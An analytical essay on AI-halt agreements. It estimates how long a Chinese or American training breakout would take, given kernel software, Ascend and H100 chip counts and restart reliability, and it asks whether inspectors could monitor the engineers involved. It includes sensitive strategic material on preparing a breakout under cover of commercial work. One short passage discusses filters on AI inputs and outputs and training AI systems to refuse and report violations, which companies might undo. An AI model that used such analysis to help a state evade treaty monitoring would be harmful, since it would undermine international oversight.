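Agents that write kernels could arguably help China more than the United States. American engineers can already download tuned CUDA kernels, so an agent that writes another one saves them relatively little. China needs many kernels that don't exist yet, or that exist only in slow versions, and it has few people who can write them. The same agent therefore removes more of the work in China, even if it performs worse on Ascend than on Nvidia chips. The EvoKernel paper makes a similar point, that such tools could help with shortages of experts.

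China also doesn't need American models for this. AscendOptimizer ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model. It also used a small OpenAI model to search its notes, but a Chinese one could easily replace it. DeepSeek has since released a stronger model.

Good tools and documentation seem to matter about as much as the language model. Chen, Shen and colleagues ran three agents on the same model, GPT-5.5, and the agents got 1%, 4% and 35% of the cases right on the hardest level. When the researchers removed AscendEvolve's library of documents, the share of kernels that compiled on the second-hardest level fell from 100% to 62%, and the share of correct cases fell from 60% to 40%. Huawei has the best documentation of its own chips and employs the people who designed them. It has also published CAKE, which saves lessons from each run for later users, subject to human review.

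The argument for the United States is that its models are about seven months ahead, on Finke's estimate, and that it can decide who uses them. The lead probably matters most in work that lacks clear tests, where there is little documentation to make up for a weaker model. In a breakout, American labs could also use their unreleased models, without the restrictions they place on customers.

Those restrictions already cover some of the work discussed here. The first version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, as a commenter quoted it on a technology forum, described limits on the model's help with "building pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, or ML accelerator design". Anthropic revised the description two days later. According to Data Science Dojo, Fable 5 passes requests about developing frontier language models to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model,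 so customers still get help.

An agreement could go further and commit all the countries that host leading models to cut off a state that breaks out. A recent case suggests that this could be done in days. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it on 12 June after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. The company later restored access.

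But cutting off China's access to American models would come too late if the kernels were already finished, because the kernels would keep working without the models that helped to write them. China could have American models help with its ordinary commercial kernels for years and then reuse those kernels in a breakout. It could also keep using every Chinese model it already has. If an agreement stopped both countries from training better models, China's would probably catch up over a long pause, and the American advantage would shrink.

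AI probably eases China's shortage of kernel engineers more than it eases any shortage of engineers in the United States. American labs may gain more in research, where METR measured the speed-up, but faster research affects how good the forbidden model is and how soon the researchers have a recipe for it. It would be risky to assume that China can't write enough Ascend kernels, since Chinese models and Huawei's published tools already do a good part of that work. A shortage of engineers who can find faults on clusters of 50,000 chips or more is a stronger reason to expect a Chinese delay, because AI has shown much less ability there and China has few people to check its suggestions.

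## Turning the counts into a delay

China has few people who can find faults on a very large Ascend cluster, but that shortage matters in a breakout only if it costs time that the state wouldn't have lost anyway. An analyst can estimate the lost time with a short formula:

T = max(C, S) + N ÷ (P × u × e)

T is the time from the decision to break out to the end of pre-training. Post-training would probably add weeks or months in either country. The table defines the other symbols.

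| Symbol | Meaning | Who or what changes it |
|---|---|---|
| C | Time until the chips, power and site are ready | Chip factories, builders, power companies |
| S | Time until the software is ready | All the engineers, but mostly kernel and framework engineers |
| N | Operations the run needs | Researchers, who choose the model and the recipe |
| P | Peak speed of the whole cluster | Number and type of chips |
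| u | MFU | Kernel and framework engineers |
| e | Effective training time | Reliability and network engineers |

Builders can install machines while programmers write code, so only the longer of C and S adds to the delay. A long C can therefore hide a severe shortage of engineers until the run starts and u and e turn out to be low.

The two jobs don't overlap completely, though. Microsoft's engineers needed three to four months on working machines to learn how their new chips failed. If a state's first few thousand chips start up in month two and its engineers then need four months with them, S is at least six months, no matter how many people it hires. An analyst should therefore count S from the decision to break out and include any wait for the first chips.

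### A Chinese run on 100,000 Ascend chips

This example uses a run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 Ascend 910Cs. Blablová and Rahman put the chip's peak at 752 trillion 16-bit operations per second, close to twice the 379 trillion that Xue and colleagues give for each of its two dies. Training logs in *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a paper on dividing models among Ascend chips, imply about 353 trillion per device. A device here is apparently one die, which would mean 706 trillion for the whole chip. At 752 trillion per chip, the cluster's peak is 7.52 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Using 706 trillion instead would make each run about 6.5% longer.

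The Shenzhen team's work on DeepSeek-V4-Pro supplies two values for u, 11.67% before tuning and 34.22% after it. With the tuned software and an effective training time of 90%, the run takes

10²⁶ ÷ (7.52 × 10¹⁹ × 0.342 × 0.9) ≈ 4.3 million seconds, or 50 days

If e drops to 44%, the figure that Salpekar and colleagues calculated for 100,000 GPUs with ordinary restarts, the run takes about twice as long.

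| Software | u | e | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned, quick recovery | 34.2% | 90% | 50 days |
| Tuned, slow recovery | 34.2% | 44% | 102 days |
| Untuned, quick recovery | 11.7% | 90% | 147 days |
| Untuned, slow recovery | 11.7% | 44% | 300 days |

Every row uses the same chips, so the 250-day difference between the best and worst cases comes from things engineers work on.

The best case is probably too favorable. Its MFU comes from post-training on roughly 1,000 chips, and 100,000 chips would spend more of their time exchanging data. An effective training time of 90% is also optimistic at this size, since Meta expected only 80% from its redesigned software, on chips it knew well. ByteDance reached 97% on 9,600 GPUs over three months. But *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, reports that in that time ByteDance's monitoring caught 38,236 faults that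 gave an error signal and 5,948 that didn't. A team without ByteDance's recovery software would have lost far more time.

The worst case is too pessimistic for a national project, because the Shenzhen team has published its changes and a government would be unlikely to leave its chips on the untuned recipe for ten months. A delay of 50 to 150 days seems reasonable.

A government might also ask whether to wait for better software before it starts. Going from the untuned version to the tuned one saves 97 days, so the wait is worthwhile only if the tuning takes less than that. Microsoft's engineers needed 84 days to double their MFU. Doubling 11.7% would cut the run from 147 days to 73, so waiting for it would take

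84 + 73 = 157 days

which is ten days longer than starting at once. It would be better to start with slow software and install improvements along the way, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. For larger runs the answer changes, because the saving grows with N. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, a 2025 model by the American company xAI, took about 4 × 10²⁶ operations. On the same 100,000 Ascend chips, a run of that size would take 200 days with the tuned software and almost 590 with the untuned one.

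### An American run on a cluster already in use

The United States could use machines that had trained a large model a few weeks earlier. C and S would both be close to zero, and the breakout would take about as long as the run. On 100,000 H100s, with an MFU of 40% and the 80% that Meta expected, 10²⁶ operations take

10²⁶ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁹ × 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 3.2 million seconds, or 37 days

The result depends little on the choice of u. ByteDance reached 55.2% on 12,288 GPUs, which would shorten the run to less than four weeks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives only 21% for Nvidia's B300, but that chip's peak is more than twice as high, so 100,000 of them would need 31 days.

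China's tuned run takes only 13 days longer than the American one. If China is much slower at this scale, it will be because of S.

An American government might want a much larger run than this. Epoch AI's national project would have as much computing power as 27 million H100s. Epoch AI's production estimates imply that each of Nvidia's 2026 chips is worth about four H100s, so the project would need nearly 7 million. At Meta's estimated rate of one failure every 18 minutes per 100,000 GPUs, something would break every 16 seconds. No restart is that fast, so engineers would have to divide the run into many groups that can fail separately, on a scale that nobody has tried. Epoch AI also points out that a large scale-up needs time for experiments and "derisking runs". For a jump of this size, S could easily be more than a year even with all of America's engineers.

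### What a long halt would do

No study has measured how quickly a team that trains frontier models loses its skills, so the effect of a halt is largely guesswork. If 15% of the people with experience of very large runs left the field each year, and nobody replaced them because the cap ruled out the runs on which replacements would learn, 72% would remain after two years and 44% after five. The 350 to 2,100 Americans estimated to have this experience would fall to between 155 and 930 after five years. Many of those who left would still live in the country, and the government could ask them back, though they would need time to catch up.

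The software would age as well. Nvidia brings out a new generation of chips every year or two, so after a three-year halt the newest data centres would contain chips that nobody had used for a large training run. Companies would still serve models on these chips, so they would maintain the drivers and the ordinary kernels. But the kernels that calculate gradients would be out of date, and so would the software that restarts 100,000 chips after a fault. The team would be in much the same position as Microsoft's with its new chips, and S might rise from a few weeks to three to six months.

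Engineers could slow this decay without breaking the agreement by practising on permitted runs. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows approved runs of up to 10²⁴ operations, which 100,000 H100s would finish in about nine hours. At one failure every 18 minutes, staff would see about 29 failures in a run of that size. The run would test the start-up, the network and the recovery software at full scale, but it would not expose the rare faults that appear after weeks.

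China has less of this experience to lose, but a halt would slow the improvement of Huawei's software. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's software improved as leading labs pushed the chips to their limits and exposed slow kernels and weak communication code for Nvidia to fix. Chinese labs could do the same for Huawei, but a cap would limit them to inference and small training runs.

The loss of skills during a halt probably does more harm to the side that keeps to the agreement, because a state planning a breakout chooses the date and can retrain people beforehand, which a state responding to one can't do.

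How much this matters depends on how good AI is when the halt begins. Gan discusses Plan A, a proposal by the nonprofit AI Futures Project to pause development from 2035 to 2040, with AI at the level of top human experts. AI that capable could presumably do the engineers' work, so dispersed teams would matter much less than in a halt that began with today's models.

### How long the Ascend software would take

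The recorded runs on new chips suggest that S in China could be anywhere from a few weeks to a year. At the short end, Huawei and its partners finished post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro six weeks after DeepSeek released the preview. Microsoft's three to four months are a better guide to a first run on an unfamiliar cluster. If that run is also much larger than any before it, OpenAI's year of preparation for GPT-4.5 is a better guide.

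DeepSeek's own attempts give an even longer interval. The failure of its R2 run on Ascend became public in August 2025, and the next attempt is reportedly due in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the news to the Chinese outlet STAR Market Daily, which cited industry sources. The gap would be at least 16 months, but DeepSeek had Nvidia chips to fall back on and no emergency, so a government in a hurry should be faster. If V5 does train on Ascend, the S for a similar run afterwards would drop to a few weeks.

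In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman wrote that Huawei was sending teams to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help those companies port their training code from CUDA and keep it running. A government could shorten S by putting all of these teams on one project. AI agents that write kernels should shorten S further, though they help much less with the part of S that needs time on the cluster.

The next table combines S with three values of C. One month is a guess for an existing cluster that the government only has to clear of other work. The other two come from Epoch AI, which notes that xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, while 16 months for a similar project is usually considered very impressive. Each entry also includes the 50-day run.

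| Software ready after | Existing cluster (C = 1 month) | Record construction (C = 4 months) | Fast construction (C = 16 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.6 months | 5.6 months | 17.6 months |
| 6 months | 7.6 months | 7.6 months | 17.6 months |
| 12 months | 13.6 months | 13.6 months | 17.6 months |

Engineers determine nearly all of the delay on an existing cluster, where a slow port can add 11 months, but they add none before the run starts at a site that takes 16 months to build. Whether they would hold up a Chinese breakout therefore depends first on whether China already has a suitable cluster. Huawei's promise to support 100,000 cards in Beijing during 2026 suggests that China might soon have one.

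### Chip supply as the rival constraint

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend units in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. Together, the 2026 units would have the peak speed of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output that year. The main limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory stacked next to the processor. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American export controls took effect, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei would produce around a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028.

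China has enough chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations, though a shortage of engineers might still stop it. Together, 100,000 Ascend 910Cs have the peak speed of about 76,000 H100s, which is 9% of the 2026 output. Customers have already installed almost four times that many.

A run of 10²⁷ operations in 100 days is a different matter. Even with the tuned software and 90% effective training time, it would need

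10²⁷ ÷ (0.342 × 0.9 × 8.64 million seconds) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations per second

or about 500,000 Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 430,000 of them in 2026. Half of the year's 1.5 million units are Ascend 950PRs, which have slower memory and which Huawei designed for the first stage of inference, so they would be poor at training. The Ascend 950DT suits training better, but there will be only about 320,000 of those. The run would take more than three-quarters of the year's output of chips suitable for training. The same computing power is less than 2% of Nvidia's production for 2026.

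Engineers who can raise u matter more when chips are this scarce. With the untuned recipe, the run would need nearly 1.5 million 910Cs, about as many chips of all kinds as Huawei will make in 2026. A 10% improvement in MFU would save 45,000 chips. Engineers who could only shorten S may make no difference, because the chips arrive too late for a shorter S to matter.

### Replacing engineers with chips, and chips with engineers

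In theory, a state with poor software could make up for it by using 2.93 times as many chips, which would be 293,000 instead of 100,000 for the Chinese run. But more chips also mean more failures, which lowers e.

Meta's figures show how quickly this can cancel the gain. Let n be the size of the cluster in units of 100,000 chips. A failure then comes every 18 ÷ n minutes, and if each one stops the cluster for ten minutes, the useful speed is proportional to

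n × (1 − 10n ÷ 18)

A cluster of 50,000 chips does the work of 36,000 perfectly reliable ones. With 90,000 chips, this rises to 45,000, but with 150,000 it falls to 25,000. Useful speed peaks when the cluster loses half of its time to restarts, and each chip added beyond that point slows the run. If engineers cut the stall to three minutes, the peak moves from 90,000 chips to 300,000. This calculation treats the stall as fixed, although a smaller cluster restarts faster. It also leaves out the option of running the chips as several loosely connected groups. But a government that built a larger cluster to make up for a shortage of engineers would still need some of its best engineers to make it work.

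Huawei's newest systems have a similar problem. To compensate for weaker chips, the company plans to connect up to 8,192 of them in one fast network, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia's 72 chips can all exchange data at full speed, while Huawei's network is fast between neighbours and slower across the whole system. Engineers therefore have to write software that keeps the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips.

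Engineers can also replace chips only up to a point. Raising u from 34% to the 55% that ByteDance reached on Nvidia chips would cut the chips needed by about 38%, but the chip itself limits how high u can go. Blablová and Rahman work out from DeepSeek's tests that a 910C reaches about 80% of its theoretical peak, and a whole training run always does worse.

### Restart delay in "Agreements Have a Clock"

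For a government deciding whether to sign an agreement, the length of a breakout matters mainly relative to the time the government would need to respond. Gan's model allows this comparison. In it, a follower needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader if it cheats at the start of the pause, 8.61 months if it cheats after one year, and 5.74 months if it cheats after two.

Gan subtracts from this the time the leader needs to restart, which he calls the implementation delay, to get the window in which a response still helps. A shorter window requires more inspections, and each government will pay for inspections only as long as they cost less than it gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, they cost more than that once the window falls below 6.89 months. This happens in month 18.9 of the pause if the leader can restart at once, in month 14.8 if it needs one month, and in month 10.9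 if it needs two. Each month of restart delay therefore shortens the agreement by about four months.

Gan's model doesn't include staff, but the leader's engineers affect the implementation delay. For the agreement to survive, the leader must be able to restart within 3.4 months if the breakout comes in month 6, within 1.7 months in month 12, and within about six days in month 18. If the United States had let its teams disperse and needed three months to restart, the agreement would fail around month 7. Gan chose the values behind these figures for illustration, so the shrinking of the allowed delay over time matters more than the exact numbers.

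The follower's engineers matter too. Gan assumes that the follower begins at full speed on the day it decides to cheat. If a follower that decided in month 18 first had to spend six months on its software, it would need

6 + 5.74 = 11.74 months

instead of 7.10. The six months of preparation delay it by only 4.6 months, because it keeps gaining chips while it prepares. If it could do the same work before the decision, under the cover of ordinary commercial projects, the leader would gain no time at all.

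Low MFU does less harm in Gan's model than in the formula. Wasting half of the follower's computing power has the same effect as halving its chips, and because research speed grows only with the square root of compute, the follower's own research slows by 29%. Gan finds that a 25% cut lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, so a 29% cut would lengthen it to somewhat less than 14. The effect is small because the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas, which it absorbs without effort in the model. In practice, engineers have to turn someone else's method into working kernels and training code, so a shortage of them would probably slow the follower by more than this.

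The window would also shrink more slowly if the follower were China and had to rely on Huawei. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, or grows 16-fold in two years. By Epoch AI's estimates, the Ascend chips made in 2025 and 2026 are equivalent to roughly 1.5 million H100s. Even another million a year would bring the total to only 3.5 million by the end of 2028, or 2.3 times as much. Nvidia chips, smuggled memory and other Chinese chip makers would add to that, but hardly enough to reach 16 times.

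## Whether an agreement could watch these engineers

If China decided to cheat on an agreement and then spent six months preparing the software for its Ascend chips, the United States would benefit from the delay only if somebody noticed the work. Satellites and sales records can reveal chips and power plants, but software leaves far fewer traces, so inspectors would have to learn about it mostly from the people who write and run it.

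### What proposed agreements say about people

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Five would protect whistleblowers, four would use interviews or human intelligence, and only two would monitor researchers' employment. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is the first author of both proposals that would monitor employment.

Article VIII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify, and Article IX describes how countries would check this. Each country would need an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring subjects, explains the limits to them and punishes violations. The agency would also run a secure channel for anyone who makes a restricted discovery by accident.

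American and Chinese officials could then interview people who used to do restricted research or now work close to it. The interviewee's own government may oversee the conversation. Officials could also monitor these people's employment status and place auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI developers. The version of *Article IX* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the danger of superintelligence, adds the researchers' "whereabouts" to what officials could monitor, which is much more intrusive.

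Scher and colleagues think watching these engineers is feasible because the group is small. They put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000. The contributor lists for six models, including GPT-5, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, add up to 2,708 names, and the rest is an allowance for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that publish no comparable list. They estimate that the people critical to frontier development probably number in the hundreds, citing David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI lab, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget. Both estimates are rough, and the second relies on one manager's opinion about who can lead a project, which is weak evidence of how many engineers the project needs.

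Article X bans retaliation against whistleblowers, cancels any confidentiality contract that would stop a report, and promises asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A good tip could lead to an inspection within 24 hours, but only if the Executive Council agrees by consensus. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either could presumably block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse such inspections, though no government has ever asked for one.

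### The personnel layers in the "six layers" report

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check what a country does with its chips. One uses security features inside the chips and two use devices attached to them. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence, which all rely on large groups finding it hard to keep a secret. These three need little new technology, so governments could start them quickly. Scher and Thiergart estimate that whistleblower programmes and interviews could be ready in less than a year. Baker and colleagues are less sure how well the three would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

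Besides a telephone line, their whistleblower programme would have companies regularly send staff to an office secured by the inspecting side, where everyone would stay for the same length of time so that nobody stands out. Employees could use a supervised computer there to read what their employer has declared about their work and report whether it is true. For example, a reliability engineer might read that a cluster only serves existing models, but remember restarting a training run on it the week before. Inspectors would also check that the company had sent the right people by looking at their publications and questioning them on what their job requires them to know.

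Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many potential witnesses. OpenAI, for instance, thanked Microsoft for designing and managing the infrastructure for GPT-4 without naming the staff who did it.

### Whether the rules would cover engineers

Article X already protects engineers, because it covers employees, contractors and suppliers of every kind. The interviews and employment checks in Article IX apply only to people in or near restricted research, so whether they cover these engineers depends on how Article VIII defines that research.

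Article VIII clearly covers some engineering, including the design of better AI chips and training methods that would work outside monitored facilities, which framework and network engineers help to develop. Its coverage of kernel tuning is less clear. The article also restricts training methods that "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" for general-purpose AI. The Shenzhen team's work on DeepSeek-V4-Pro cut the chip time for a given run by about two-thirds without changing the number of operations. If "resources" are measured in FLOP, as in the draft's compute cap, kernel tuning is unrestricted. The treaty's technical body could settle this without an amendment, since the draft lets it revise such definitions unless the Executive Council objects.

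### What inspectors could learn

The engineers with experience of very large runs are few enough to interview. The estimates for the two countries add up to between 450 and 3,600 people who have worked on runs with more than 10,000 chips. Suppose that an interview takes two inspectors a full day, including preparation and notes. Seeing all 3,600 people once a year would take 7,200 working days, or

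7,200 ÷ 220 ≈ 33 inspectors

if each works 220 days a year. Interviewing the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences, another of the draft's estimates, would take more than 600.

Engineers also differ in what they know. The table below is a judgement, but Baker and colleagues also name the people who design, set up and maintain clusters as likely witnesses to an undeclared cluster.

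| Job | What the person would probably know | Lawful work that needs the same skills |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability engineers | Whether one job keeps a whole cluster busy for weeks | Running a data centre that serves existing models |
| Network engineers | Whether someone is connecting tens of thousands of chips for a single job | Cloud networks |
| Kernel engineers | Whether the employer wants fast kernels for calculating gradients | Kernels for existing models and small training runs |
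| Operations staff | That a site exists and roughly how many machines it has | Any data centre |

Reliability engineers are probably the best witnesses, because they could recognize an illegal training run by its length without understanding the model. The largest run the draft treaty permits would take less than a day on 100,000 H100s or Ascend 910Cs, so an engineer still restarting the same job on such a cluster in its third week would know it was illegal.

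Inspectors could draw up a first list of names from public sources, since engineers sign papers and contribute code, and Huawei develops CANN in the open. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check research limits, including having intelligence agencies look for unusual hiring and chip rentals. Scher also notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already collects scientific literature to help it find undeclared nuclear work.

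The signal from engineers leaving their usual work would be strongest for a large new Chinese project. At most about 300 people have worked on Ascend runs above 10,000 chips. If a project needed 50 of them, at least about one in six would leave at about the same time, and their colleagues would notice even if inspectors didn't.

### Why the signal is weak for most breakouts

Engineers have to move only if a project needs a new team. A state can break out on a cluster it already uses without moving anyone. The United States would probably do it this way, and this is also the fastest kind of breakout, so watching engineers would give the least warning where warning matters most. Inspectors would have to rely on the continuous chip monitoring that the draft requires at declared data centres.

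A slow port of AI software to Chinese chips would give inspectors more time, but the work looks a lot like ordinary commercial engineering. The draft agreement lets countries keep running today's models and train small new ones, so companies will still hire engineers to write Ascend kernels and repair clusters. They may well hire more than before, because better kernels make it cheaper to serve customers.

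Inspectors could learn little about this from employment records. If 15% of the 3,600 engineers changed jobs in a year, inspectors would have 540 moves to look into, almost all of them innocent. If a company lent an engineer to a government project, the move would not appear in the records, because the employer would stay the same. Inspectors would learn more by asking companies which staff they have lent out and to whom.

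China also has thousands of people below the top level who can write simple kernels or swap broken machines. Interviewing them would take far more inspectors and probably reveal little, because most would see only a small part of a project.

Checking the work itself would be more efficient. Scher proposes that AI review the code at high-risk organisations and report only possible violations. Such a tool could flag communication software tuned for training on 50,000 chips, which lawful runs probably wouldn't need, without flagging inference kernels. But Scher's examples are about new training algorithms, and nobody seems to have tested this kind of review on infrastructure code.

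### AI agents and the size of the team

Every method that relies on witnesses becomes weaker as AI agents replace people. Baker and colleagues expect some witnesses to remain even if agents do all the engineering, such as the organisation's leaders and the staff who build and maintain data centres. Kernel engineers would probably be the first group no longer worth watching, because agents already write many kernels, while people still have to deal with faults on very large clusters.

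Scher goes further, arguing that once AI can do the research, a secret project would need only computing power. Undeclared data centres would then be the main problem for inspectors. AI agents also need chips to run on, so he suggests automatic filters to detect restricted research in AI systems' inputs and outputs. Monitoring AI raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people, but the filters would give real confidence only if they covered almost all of the relevant chips.

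Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Companies might skip or undo this training, but the people who did so would know about the violation and could report it.

### Who would do the inspecting

An inspector who questions a network engineer has to understand the answers, so the inspectorate would need people with the same scarce skills. AMC Insights (2026) puts the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers at frontier companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. It also warns that the chemical weapons inspectorate loses expertise because it limits staff to seven years.

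This problem is cheap to solve for a small group of inspectors. Paying 33 of them $500,000 each would cost $16.5 million a year, a tiny fraction of the price of a frontier cluster. A halt would also put many suitable people out of work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so that they wouldn't sell their knowledge. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for paying AI researchers as well as threatening them with penalties. Hiring former frontier engineers as inspectors would similarly keep them away from a breakout, although it would also keep their skills fresh.

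### Civil liberties

Nearly everyone on the inspectors' list would have done nothing wrong. An engineer could be listed for keeping a company's cluster running before the agreement, and might have to explain every job change for as long as the halt lasted, potentially decades. Scher warns that governments could misuse such tools for political repression, surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research.

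Scher and colleagues accept that tracking researchers could help authoritarian governments, but argue that racing to superintelligence is much more dangerous, because it could give one to ten people unrivalled power. This is a reason to prefer the whole agreement to none, but it doesn't justify each measure in it. Employment monitoring looks hard to justify for engineers, given how little it would reveal.

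Baker and colleagues' safeguards include shared control by several countries, narrow powers, openness about how governments use those powers, and confidential handling of personal information. They would also limit interviews to questions both sides have agreed on, and companies could ask their staff afterwards whether an inspector had pressed them for trade secrets.

The proposals differ on lie detectors. Scher suggests that governments fund research into better ones, arguing that even a weak signal could prompt a closer look. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend this because the technology could be abused. Their caution seems right, since a reliable lie detector would be useful to any police force and would outlast the agreement.

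Having the home government oversee interviews protects engineers from foreign officials but makes it dangerous to report that government. Secured offices help reduce that danger. Many American engineers were born abroad, and those with family in China might be afraid of questions from Chinese officials. Baker and colleagues mention that a national inspection office could hire citizens of other countries to conduct the interviews, which would help ease that fear.

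Asylum would be hard to deliver in China, which requires some AI staff and some executives' families to get approval to travel. The draft forbids restricting people's movement to punish whistleblowing, but Beijing imposed these rules in advance and on everyone on its list. For the promise of asylum to mean much, China would have to relax them when it joined.

A register of engineers could make a breakout easier. Article IX has each government's own agency keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields. If that included infrastructure and kernel engineers, the agency would have a current list of people to call up. For chip manufacturing, Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring companies instead of individuals because it costs less. Inspectors could also monitor companies that run large clusters, by interviewing whoever is on shift and checking what the machines are doing, without keeping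 a permanent file on anyone.
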